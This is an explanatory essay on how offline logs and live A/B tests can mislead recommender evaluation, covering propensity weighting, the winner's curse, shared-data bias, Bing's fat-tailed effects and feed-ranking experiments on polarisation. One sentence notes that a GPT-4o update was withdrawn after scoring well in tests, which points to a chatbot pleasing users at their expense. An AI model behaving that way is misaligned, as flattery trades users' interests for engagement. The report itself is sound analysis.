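In the two-song example, the old system showed song B a tenth of the time. For a new system that always shows B, each logged like for B therefore has a weight of 10, and each like for A has a weight of 0. The estimate is 20 × 10/1,000 = 0.2, which is correct.

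The method works less well for items that the old system rarely showed. Suppose the old system showed an item once in every 1,000 impressions and the new system always shows it. Each click on the item then has a weight of 1,000. In a log of 10,000 impressions, one such click adds 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 to the estimated click rate.

Such a log will contain about ten showings of the item and, if the item's true click rate is 0.05, half a click on average. It has a 61% chance of containing no clicks, which gives an estimate of 0; a 30% chance of one click, which gives 0.1; and a 9% chance of two or more, which gives at least 0.2. The estimates average 0.05 over many logs, so the method is unbiased, but no single log of this size can give an estimate of 0.05.

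Bastani and colleagues describe the problem as high variance. A short calculation shows that the errors can also have a heavy tail. Suppose the new system has one item that it would show to each user, and call the old system's chance of showing her that item p. Let p be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users. A logged impression gets a weight above w only if p is below 1/w and the old system happened to show the item anyway. For w above 1, the probability of this is the integral of p from 0 to 1/w, which is

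1/(2w²)

The weights follow a power law with a tail index of 2, so their variance is infinite. Averaging over a long log makes extreme errors rarer but does not change the tail index. An estimated click rate can't fall below zero but can be far above the true rate, so the long tail consists of overestimates.

So a heavy-tailed gap does not require a feedback loop. This source of it is also closer to the theorems than the simulated user of the previous section was. Different candidates favour different items and so have different errors, which means that the tail runs across candidate algorithms, as the theorems require. The goal, a click rate, can't exceed 1, so this is close to the earlier case in which very strict selection did no better than chance. (The errors here aren't quite independent of the goal, since items with higher click rates also have more variable estimates.)

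The weights have an upper limit if the old system gives every item some minimum chance of appearing. If that minimum is one in 1,000, no weight can exceed 1,000. But many recommenders show only the items with the highest scores, so the log contains nothing about the items they never show. Weighting can't make up for this missing data, which is one reason some platforms show a few items at random.

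The weights are also only as accurate as the propensities. Jadidinejad and colleagues had no record of what the old systems would have shown, so they estimated propensities from each item's popularity. Weighting raised tau only from 0.62 to 0.64 on the Yahoo data and from 0.20 to 0.23 on Coat, and neither change was statistically significant.

### The winner's curse

Modest errors in each score can produce a large error in the best score, because the candidate with the highest score tends to be one that the test overrated. This is called the winner's curse. For example, when all the candidates are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest positive error. The table shows the average size of that error, in standard deviations, for normal errors and for errors that follow a power law with index 3.

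| Number of candidates | Normal errors | Power law, tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 32 |

With ten candidates, it hardly matters whether the errors are normal or follow the power law. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 makes the winner's error about one and a half times as large with normal errors, but almost six times as large under the power law. At a hundred experiments a week, YouTube's automated agents would need about two years to run 10,000 live tests. Offline tests take far fewer resources, so a company could score that many candidates offline much sooner.

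Inverse propensity weighting makes the curse worse. Suppose 100 candidates each always show a different rare item, and every item has a true click rate of 0.05, as in the earlier example. The best of the 100 estimates will then be 0.3 or higher about three times out of four, at least six times the true rate.

The usual remedy is to choose the winner on one half of the data and score it again on the other. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies how to estimate the value of the winning version in a randomised experiment, explains that this removes the winner's curse. But estimates from half the data are less precise, and the chosen version may still not be the best one. In the example of the rare items, the second half would give an estimate that is correct on average, but the choice among the 100 candidates would have been no better than random.

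Splitting can also fail to remove the bias. Engineers often train a model to predict how users would have responded to items they never saw, then average its predictions instead of reweighting the log. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives two examples in which such an evaluation stays too optimistic even if engineers train the evaluating model on completely fresh data.

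In the first example, the model has the wrong shape. Suppose that as a setting increases from 0 to 1, the true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at a setting of 0.99, then falls steeply to 0 at a setting of 1. If engineers fit a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from random settings, its slope is 0.995. The line is very accurate on average, with a mean squared error of about 0.003, but it implies that the best setting is 1, where it predicts an outcome of 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Fitting the line to fresh data would produce the same mistake.

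In the second example, the model has the right form, but the data contain too little variety. An agency has sent nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A. Their outcomes depend on a personal trait, say education, and not on the city. With almost everyone in B, there is too little data to determine whether education helps everywhere or only in B. Engineers usually apply regularisation, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. Here it attributes half of education's effect to a benefit that applies everywhere and half to a benefit specific to B. The model then predicts that people with little education would do better in A, where their lack of education seems to matter only half as much. If one standard deviation of education improves outcomes by b, the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2b from assigning people to cities by education. The true gain is zero, and a second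 model trained on fresh data would make nearly the same prediction.

They also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations in the United States, with no assignment able to raise the overall employment rate. Evaluating the assignments with a predictive model nevertheless showed gains of around 60%. Two published studies of real refugee data had used the same kind of evaluation and reported gains of 22% to 75%. After seeing the criticism, one of the two teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a predictive model. Bastani and colleagues also reviewed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated the benefit of a data-driven decision rule. Of these, 53 evaluated the rule with a predictive model, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the rule.

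The same problem arises in recommenders, though these papers are not about them. To fill a page, a recommender predicts a response to each item and shows the items with the highest predictions, which are also the ones it is most likely to have overrated. The phantom gain in the refugee simulation comes from systematic error, so it would recur each time someone repeated the evaluation. A heavy tail, by contrast, would make most evaluations roughly right and a few very wrong.

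Inverse propensity weighting on held-out data avoids the systematic error if the propensities are known, but its estimates may be too noisy to be useful. Bastani and colleagues (2025) explain that when a new decision rule differs a lot from the old one, few of the logged decisions match it, so a real improvement may not be statistically significant. In the example of the item shown once in 1,000 times, only about ten of the 10,000 logged impressions provide information about the new system. Benefits are therefore easiest to confirm when the new rule differs little from the old one.

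Splitting the data removes the bias in an A/B test that compares a fixed list of versions. The average outcome for each version is then an unbiased estimate of its performance during the test, without weights or a predictive model.

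## What do live A/B tests miss?

A live test measures how real people respond to the new recommendations, which avoids most of the problems with old logs. The company assigns users at random, so apart from the version they get, the two groups differ only by chance. If the new version changes people's tastes within a few days, the results include that too.

The company wants to know how much better or worse the platform would do if everyone had the new version instead of the old one. But in the test, both versions run on the same platform at the same time. The difference between the groups measures this only if neither version affects the group using the other, and if the effects that appear during the test are the ones that last.

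### Two versions, one log

Recommenders often keep learning during a test, and both versions often learn from data from all users. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error in the test's estimate symbiosis bias.

Suppose the new version shows more newly published videos than the old one. It shows a day-old cooking video 1,000 times to the test group and gets 200 clicks. Those clicks go into the shared log, and both models retrain on it overnight. The old model would otherwise have had almost no data on the video. Now it predicts a 0.2 chance of a click and starts recommending the video to the control group. Engagement in the control group rises because of the new version, so the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

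In Brennan and colleagues' model, a user's outcome depends on both the version she uses and the data that other users supply. Suppose the new version's only advantage is that it gathers better data. Training on its data adds 3 minutes to each user's daily viewing, while training on the old version's data adds 1 minute. Launching the new version would then increase viewing by 2 minutes a day per user. But in a test with equal groups, both models train on the same mixture of data, which adds 2 minutes for everyone, so the measured difference is zero.

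The researchers also simulated tests with 100 users and 1,000 items, which became available ten at a time. They compared four recommenders, including one that chose at random and one with perfect information about users' tastes. Most pairings produced some bias, and in the worst cases the test overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often people accepted a version's recommendations. The bias often affected one version more than the other. For example, a recommender can learn a lot from the data produced by a competitor that chooses at random, while the random one learns nothing from its competitor's data.

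One company ran a test on a real platform, a global recommender with millions of users. It assigned whole countries to either the old version or a new one that boosted recently published content. In countries that kept the old version, people engaged more with recent content if their earlier viewing had overlapped more with that of countries on the new version. The same kind of overlap made almost no difference in countries on the new version.

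Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, cite this test as a demonstration of symbiosis bias. Brennan and colleagues are more cautious, because they compared countries before and during the test and did not assign the overlap at random. Countries that watch the same things also tend to follow the same trends, so a popular new series could have produced a similar pattern without shared training data. The countries with the new version showed no such pattern, which counts against this explanation, but people there were already getting more recent content and may have had less room to respond to a trend.

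Shared data can also hide the kind of feedback loop that might produce a heavy tail. In the earlier watch-time example, the model predicts θ hours, people watch 1 + rθ hours, and a version with r = 0.9 eventually raises viewing to 10 hours. Suppose a test gives this version to 5% of users, while everyone else has a version with r = 0 and watches for 1 hour. If both models learn the average of the shared log, their prediction settles where

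θ = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (1 + 0.9θ)

which gives θ = 1.05. The test group watches for 1.94 hours, however long the test lasts. Even a version with r just below 1, whose viewing would grow almost without limit after a launch, would reach only about 2.05 hours in the test. So viewing after launch could follow a power law across candidate versions while every test result fell between 1 and 2.05 hours.

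This calculation assumes that the model makes one prediction for all users. If it predicted each user's viewing from her own history, more of the loop would stay within the test group, and a long enough test would reveal it. Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should preserve the feedback loop within each version and suppress the one between versions. Giving each version its own data would do this, but each would then have less data to learn from.

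### When the worse version wins

A company may not care whether an improvement is 20% or 25%, as long as the test identifies the better version. Li and colleagues therefore ask when shared data would lead to the wrong choice. They model each version as a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and learns from the results. It has to balance exploration (trying options to learn about them) against exploitation (choosing whatever looks best so far).

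For example, suppose 80% of viewers would like video A and 20% would like video B. A greedy version shows each video once and from then on shows whichever has the higher share of likes. There is a 4% chance that A's first viewer dislikes it and B's first viewer likes it. A's share is then 0 and B's always stays above 0, so the greedy version shows B forever. Over many such pairs of videos, this mistake alone lowers the average by 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 likes per view.

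An exploring version does the same but picks a video at random 1% of the time. It recovers from an unlucky start because it occasionally tries A. However, half of its random choices are B, which loses 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.003 likes per view. In a shared test, the greedy version also uses the results of those random choices, so it recovers without making any itself.

| Version | Likes per view if everyone has it | Likes per view in a shared test |
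|---|---|---|
| Greedy | At most 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Exploring | 0.797 | 0.797 |

(These are long-run averages over many pairs of videos.) The exploring version is better, but the greedy version wins the test.

Li and colleagues prove results of this kind for two standard families of exploring algorithms. When a greedy algorithm runs alone, its total loss relative to always choosing the best option grows in proportion to the number of users. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, its total loss stays below a fixed limit. The exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing, so the greedy algorithm looks better in the test.

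If one version is worse because it explores too much, the test still picks the right version on average, since excess exploration wastes recommendations whether or not another version shares the data. Li and colleagues state this as a general observation, but their proofs cover particular algorithms, and real recommenders differ in many ways besides how much they explore. Their model also assumes that people's tastes never change, so the results apply only to what the platform learns about its users and don't cover how its recommendations affect them.

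Companies usually increase a new version's share of users in steps, so they can check how each increase affects the average outcome across the whole platform. If giving more users to the apparent winner lowers that average, the winner may have been relying on the other version's exploration. In the greedy case, the average must drop at some point as the greedy version's share rises from 0% to 100%. But a small exploring group may gather enough data to keep the greedy version performing well, in which case the drop may not appear until the full launch.

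### Changes that take longer than the test

Giving each version its own data would not help if people change slowly. In an earlier example, average viewing closed a fifth of the remaining gap to its new level each week. A one-week test would measure 20% of the eventual change, and a four-week test 59%.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied 1,466 experiments on the Bing search engine. The experiments lasted 7 to 28 days. The average was 10.8 days, which would be long enough to measure about 29% of the change in that example. Bing's engineers considered two measures of long-run engagement more important than the short-run ones, but changes in them were so hard to detect that most launch decisions relied on short-run measures, such as the success rate (the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for).

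The tests revealed little about long-run engagement, even with an average of 19 million users each. For one of the two measures, the results had a reported standard deviation of 0.158% across experiments, and the average standard error of a single result was also 0.158%. Chance alone could therefore account for nearly all the variation. For the success rate, the standard deviation was 0.063% and the average standard error was only 0.029%, so most of the variation was real. A company that relies on whichever measure gives clear results will tend to choose the short-run success rate.

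Some companies have run much longer experiments. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured how the ads on Google's search pages affect people's later willingness to click on ads. One of their methods showed two groups different ads for a long period, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in click rates had to come from what people had learned earlier. People became less willing to click after seeing poor ads and more willing after seeing good ones. Google then halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages. In a short test, most of the missing ads would have appeared as lost revenue, but the researchers estimated that people's greater willingness to click would make the change profitable in the long run.

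In 2022, Facebook's analysts reported a similar reversal in an experiment that sent people far fewer notifications. People used the app less at first, but the loss shrank over the following months and eventually turned into a gain.

In both cases, a short test would have rejected a change that later proved beneficial. A short test can also favour a bad change, since users may welcome it before they tire of it or notice its drawbacks. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days, although the update had done well in A/B tests. A longer test would correct the first kind of error and some of the second, but a habit-forming version would still do well if the company judged the results by engagement.

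### Effects that need the whole platform

Some changes would not appear in the test no matter how long it ran. Suppose a new ranking doubles the views of long videos, and making a video longer takes a creator 20% more work. In a test on 5% of users, a creator who gets 10,000 views would gain about 500 by making longer videos, or 5%, which isn't worth the extra work. After the launch, longer videos would double her views. So almost no creators lengthen their videos until after the launch, when many do.

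Even if some creators did respond during the test, comparing the two groups would miss most of the effect, because both choose from the same catalogue and the longer videos would be available to both. If users came to dislike a platform full of long videos, the company would learn this only after the launch.

Tests that assign items, rather than users, to versions have a related problem. Li and colleagues describe a company that boosts 1% of new content in its ranking. The boosted items compete mainly with unboosted items, which would no longer be true if the company boosted all new content. Suppose 100 new videos compete for ten places, so that each has a 10% chance of getting one. Boosting one video might raise its chance to 50%, but boosting all of them equally would leave each at 10%, because there are still only ten places.

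Users also influence each other. People in the control group may see posts because their friends in the test group liked or commented on them, which makes the two groups more alike. The company in the field experiment assigned whole countries partly to limit this, since friends often live in the same country. Social norms also depend on what most people do. If a new version rewards angry replies but only 5% of users have it, a typical person in the test group may still read comments mostly from people on the old version, so she has little reason to think angry replies have become normal. After the launch, everyone gets the same encouragement at once, and each angry reply makes the next one seem more acceptable.

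Launches can also interact. Azevedo and colleagues assume that the gains from different changes add up, and they note that technology companies mostly run many tests in parallel and analyse each one separately. This is reasonable when changes affect unrelated parts of a product. But ten changes that each add one notification a day could all pass their tests, even if ten extra notifications a day would make people turn notifications off. To find out, the company would need to compare users who get all ten changes with users who get none.

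These examples show why a test could miss such effects, but not how large the effects are on real platforms. Measuring them requires comparing whole platforms, or at least parts of one platform that share few creators and users. A company that launches a version in a few countries comes closer to this than one that tests it on scattered individuals. But it has far fewer independent groups to compare, so it is unlikely to learn much about rare, extreme outcomes.

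### Fat tails at Bing

Live tests can show how the effects of candidate changes are distributed, at least during the test. Azevedo and colleagues used the Bing experiments to study this distribution. They included only changes to search ranking and the user interface, and only English-speaking users in the United States. They also removed experiments that had fewer than a million users or showed signs of faulty data.

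The average change in the success rate was only 0.001%, and the middle half of the results spanned just 0.036 percentage points. The biggest improvement was 1.525%, which is 24 standard deviations above the average and would be practically impossible under a bell curve. Bing's engineers valued a 1% improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars, so one change like this could be worth more than a great many ordinary ones.

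A measured effect is the true effect plus sampling error. With millions of users in each experiment, the error follows something close to a bell curve with a known standard deviation. The researchers assumed that the true effects followed a Student's t distribution and found the centre, spread and tail index that made the observed results most likely. For the success rate, the estimated tail index was 1.15. An effect ten times as large would then be only about 14 times as rare, and the variance of true effects would be infinite. The estimates for three other short-run measures ranged from 0.84 to 1.32. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses an index of about 1.31 for Bing and cites evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

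The exact index is less certain than the general result. It depends heavily on a few extreme experiments, and the t distribution has a power-law tail by assumption. A log-normal distribution might fit nearly as well. The tail must also end somewhere, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. The t distribution is also symmetric, but the largest measured gain in the success rate was seven times the largest loss (0.220%). The evidence for an extreme tail in this measure therefore comes mostly from unexpectedly good changes.

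If the goal is the true effect on the success rate during the test, the gap between the measured effect and the goal is only sampling error. The goal has a heavier tail than this gap, which is the favourable case in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems, so an extreme score usually means a good candidate. Azevedo and colleagues give similar advice on the winner's curse. In their fitted model, a measured gain of 0.054% should count as only 0.01% because it is probably mostly luck, while a gain of 0.081% should count as 0.05% because a result that large is more likely to be real.

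They also conclude that a company with such fat tails should test more ideas, with fewer users each if necessary, because even a small test can detect a very large effect. They estimate in the 2018 paper that Bing could run 20% more experiments just by no longer screening ideas before live tests. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) still recommend this strategy when tails are very fat. The strategy makes sense if the company ultimately wants to improve the success rate itself. But if the success rate is only a stand-in for something else, testing more ideas also gives the company more chances to find one that raises the rate without helping users.

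At Bing, small edits to a mature product did not have thin-tailed effects, which removes one reason to doubt the conjecture about feedback loops. The effects on the success rate were small in absolute terms, but those on another short-run measure ranged from a fall of 13% to a rise of 5.9%. However, the conjecture requires bad outcomes that the test does not reveal. A fall that large is harmless if it appears in the test, because the company can decline to launch the change.

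The experiments can't show whether such outcomes occurred, because they measured each change's effect only during the test. The same test results would fit either of two cases. If every change lost a tenth of its measured effect after launch, the gap would have the same tail index as the measured effects, 1.15, but the change with the best score would still be the best. If most gains lasted but the few largest came from changes that people later regretted, the gap would again have a heavy tail, and choosing the change with the best score would be a mistake.

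The two long-run measures had tail indices of 4.0 and 3.8, indicating much lighter tails than those of the short-run measures. But chance could account for nearly all the variation in the long-run results, so they contain very little information about the tail of the true effects. If the estimates are right, a change with an extreme effect on the success rate rarely has an equally extreme effect on long-run engagement. The difference between the two effects would then have a clearly heavier tail than the long-run effect, which is one of the conditions for strict selection to stop helping. Even the long-run measures came from tests of at most four weeks, too short to register a habit that takes months to form.

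## Does ranking by engagement leave users worse off?

Engagement figures can't show whether a recommender is good for its users, because engineers designed the ranking to raise those figures. Researchers have therefore changed what people saw and measured other outcomes, such as whether people wanted the posts, how they felt about political opponents, or how satisfied they were with their lives. Most of these experiments took place on Facebook or Twitter (called X since July 2023), and most were about politics.

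A bad result for users can have several explanations. People may find their feed less worthwhile without suffering any lasting harm. The ranking may be harming them, in which case a different ranking would help. Or the harm may come from using the platform at all, in which case they would benefit only from using it less. An experiment that compares two feeds can't detect harm that both of them cause. When people are paid to quit, they leave the ranking and the rest of the platform together, so researchers can't tell how much of the benefit comes from escaping the ranking.

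### What people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement ranking with users' opinions of the tweets it selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the top ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones on Twitter.

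Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. But people wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022). Their answers were scored 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. The standard deviation of these scores can't exceed 1, so the advantage was at most 0.06 points, equivalent to three tweets in every hundred changing from "no" to "yes". Among political tweets, people wanted the ranked ones less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.005).

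The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political camps (0.24). After reading them, people felt angrier (0.27) and thought worse of their political opponents (0.17), but also felt a little happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues had predicted more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety because they assumed that people return to a platform that makes them feel good, but the ranked tweets increased all four emotions.

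The study shows that, for political tweets, more engagement went with less satisfaction. It can't show lasting harm, because it recorded reactions to single tweets, and everyone rated both sets instead of using one feed over time.

The researchers also picked out the ten tweets that each user had said they wanted most. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. So a ranking that does well at giving people what they ask for can do badly at making them less hostile, and vice versa.

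*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X's ranking with people's general values. In September and October 2024, the study collected the feeds of 715 American users who had also reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model judged which values each post expressed.

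People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among those accounts' posts, the ranking tended to promote those expressing values the user cared less about. The average correlation between a user's values and the promoted values was −0.15 (95% interval −0.17 to −0.13). It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

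Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible, because X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post she agrees with and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. She has a 1% chance of liking a post that annoys her and a 1% chance of replying to it. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 27, the first post scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154 and the second scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28. The annoying post ranks higher, and if she replies to it, the model learns to predict more replies to similar posts and shows her more of them.

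Nobody has tested whether this feedback loop occurs. The study was observational, and its evidence on replies is thin. It had usable records of 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and reported that 6.8% of engagement was replies, which would be about 65. It is also unclear whether people want to read posts that express their own values, since someone who cares about peace may still want news of a war.

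### Hostile posts and political opponents

If engagement ranking promotes hostile posts, it matters whether seeing more of them changes people. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Affective polarisation is hostility towards the opposing party and its supporters, as distinct from disagreement about policy.

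The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. After three days with the usual feed, a random half of one group of 727 people had hostile posts moved far down their feeds for a week. In a separate group of 529, a random half had extra hostile posts from their own political side added.

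Participants rated their feelings about the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and rated them again the day after the experiment ended. Piccardi and colleagues found that people shown fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People shown more hostile posts were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Each interval comes close to zero, but the opposite effects in separate groups strengthen the evidence. The researchers compare the change to about three years of growth in US polarisation, though it equals that many years partly because the national average moves slowly.

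The effects on emotions were larger but did not last. In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100, and people shown more rated it about 5 points higher. Sadness changed by about 4 points in each direction. When the researchers asked after the experiment how people had felt over the whole week, they found no significant differences.

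Adding about four hostile posts a day appears to have had as much effect as removing about 15, so the size of the effect doesn't seem proportional to the number of posts. During the first three days, the average participant looked at 158 posts a day, of which about 11% (roughly 17) were hostile. One group then saw about 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls, or about 15 fewer a day. The other saw about 23% more, or about four more a day. The added posts may have been more persuasive because they came from the participant's own side, but the intervals are also wide enough for one effect to be several times the other.

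The experiment shows how hostile posts affect users, but not how many of those posts they see because of engagement ranking. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than milder ones. In their data, then, ranking by engagement would promote hostile posts mainly because they are political.

The timing probably matters too. Northeastern Global News notes that Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race and an attempt to assassinate a candidate took place during the experiment. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from such a heated period and from users whose feeds were already full of politics. (Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content, and the average was 32%.)

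It is unclear whether a company would lose engagement by demoting hostile posts. The 2024 preprint of the study reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

An earlier experiment found such a loss. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from a random group of people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These people spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the control group, and what they wrote became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that people engage with toxic posts partly out of curiosity, and that more engagement does not necessarily mean they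 are better off. If so, a company that used time spent to choose between versions of its platform would tend to keep the toxic posts.

### Switching the ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's ranking as a whole in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023, they paid US users to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had used the ranked feed before the experiment and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The trial therefore measured the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching it off.

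Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.25). It also made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index (0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25% of those switched to the ranking considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. The ranking had no detectable effect on a combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarisation.

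Switching the ranking off did not move opinions back. On the same index, people who went from the ranked feed to the chronological one differed from those who kept the ranked feed by 0.017 standard deviations. The reported p-value (0.453) implies a standard error of about 0.023, small enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations.

A likely reason is that the ranking changes whom people follow. Among people new to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so people would keep seeing posts from the accounts they had followed after the ranking was gone. Gauthier and colleagues found that 7 weeks of ranking had raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in a smaller group's chronological feeds by 9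 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5).

Part of the ranking's effect therefore persists in the list of accounts a user follows, as in the earlier models where people's history matters. An experiment that turns off the ranking for long-standing users measures only the rest of the effect, so it can find no effect even if the ranking once had a large one.

The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people had chosen their original feeds. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated and used X more for news. The difference between switching on and switching off remained after the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality. They say the direction of the effect probably depends on the platform and its owner, so engagement ranking may not generally cause a conservative shift.

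A shift in political opinion isn't necessarily a harm, and some users may be glad to discover new commentators. The trial's closest measure of harm was life satisfaction, which did not change significantly. For people who switched the ranking on, it fell by an estimated 0.033 standard deviations. The p-value implies a 95% interval from a gain of about 0.04 to a loss of 0.10, so the trial would not have detected a modest loss.

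The best-known earlier trial only switched the ranking off. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 presidential election. They gave a random group of consenting users on each platform a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people on each platform took part. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time there, but the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Two related experiments, one that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources and one that removed reshared posts, also left attitudes unchanged, as Andy Guess discussed in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

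In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. The control group in the Facebook trial therefore spent part of the trial with an unusually cautious version. The trial still compares the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time, but it is a poor guide to the effects of the ranking used in ordinary months. A second limitation, raised by Gauthier and colleagues, is that nearly everyone in the trial had used ranked feeds for years, and their lists of friends and pages already reflected this.

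### Half an hour of slanted videos

Video recommendations might also lead people to more extreme views one video at a time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

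In the first three experiments, people watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. A random half got balanced recommendations, two from each side of the debate. For the other half, three of the four recommendations were on the same side as the previous video. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, and liberals chose liberal videos 6 points more often. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer with slanted recommendations. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner.

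But their opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues placed opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment was large enough to reliably detect an average shift of 0.02 to 0.04. They found only two significant shifts, both towards more conservative views in the third experiment. One was 0.03 among conservatives, and the other 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The choice of first video affected moderates more than the recommendations did.

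In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos and were assigned sequences that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. This also produced no substantial polarisation. The researchers had to construct the escalating sequences because YouTube's real recommendations tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly milder ones.

The combined effect of many such sessions depends on how quickly the effect of each one fades. Suppose a session moves a viewer by 0.005, too little for these experiments to detect. If nothing faded, a hundred sessions would move her by 0.5, half the scale. If half of the accumulated effect faded before each new session, the total would never exceed 0.01. Liu and colleagues state that they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or on small vulnerable groups.

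The experiments also compared two recommenders the researchers had designed, neither of which ranked videos by engagement. The results are good evidence that a more one-sided list doesn't quickly change most people's minds on these two issues, but only indirect evidence about engagement ranking, which might promote videos that differ in other ways, such as being angrier or longer.

### Why the political results differ

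| Experiment | What changed | Time with the changed feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Position and number of hostile posts on X, 2024 | 7 days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked or chronological feed on X, 2023 | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | None detected |
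| Liu and colleagues | Balanced or slanted videos on an imitation of YouTube, 2021–2024 | About 23 minutes | Almost none detected |

The length of the experiment can't be the main explanation, since a week was enough to find an effect on X in 2024 and three months was not enough on Facebook. An effect may also be easier to find the day after a week of hostile posts than several weeks into a new routine, when people may have adapted.

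A more important difference is what replaced the usual feed. Piccardi and colleagues changed the number of hostile posts and tried to leave everything else alone. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things, and some of the changes may offset each other. On Facebook, Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed contained less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On X, 27% of posts in the chronological feed came from news organisations, compared with 11% in the ranked one.

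The ranked feed on X was also only slightly more political than the chronological feed, at 50% of posts compared with 47%. If the share of hostile posts differed by a similarly small amount, the effect on users' feelings would probably be much smaller than that of cutting hostile posts by 91%. So hostile posts may make people colder towards opponents even if X's ranking changes the number of hostile posts too little to have much effect on those feelings.

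The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are too firmly established to change in a few weeks, while opinions on current events are less fixed. That would explain why they found an effect on opinions but not on polarisation, but Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings about the parties within a week. The Facebook trial also measured political attitudes and found no change, perhaps because it only switched the ranking off.

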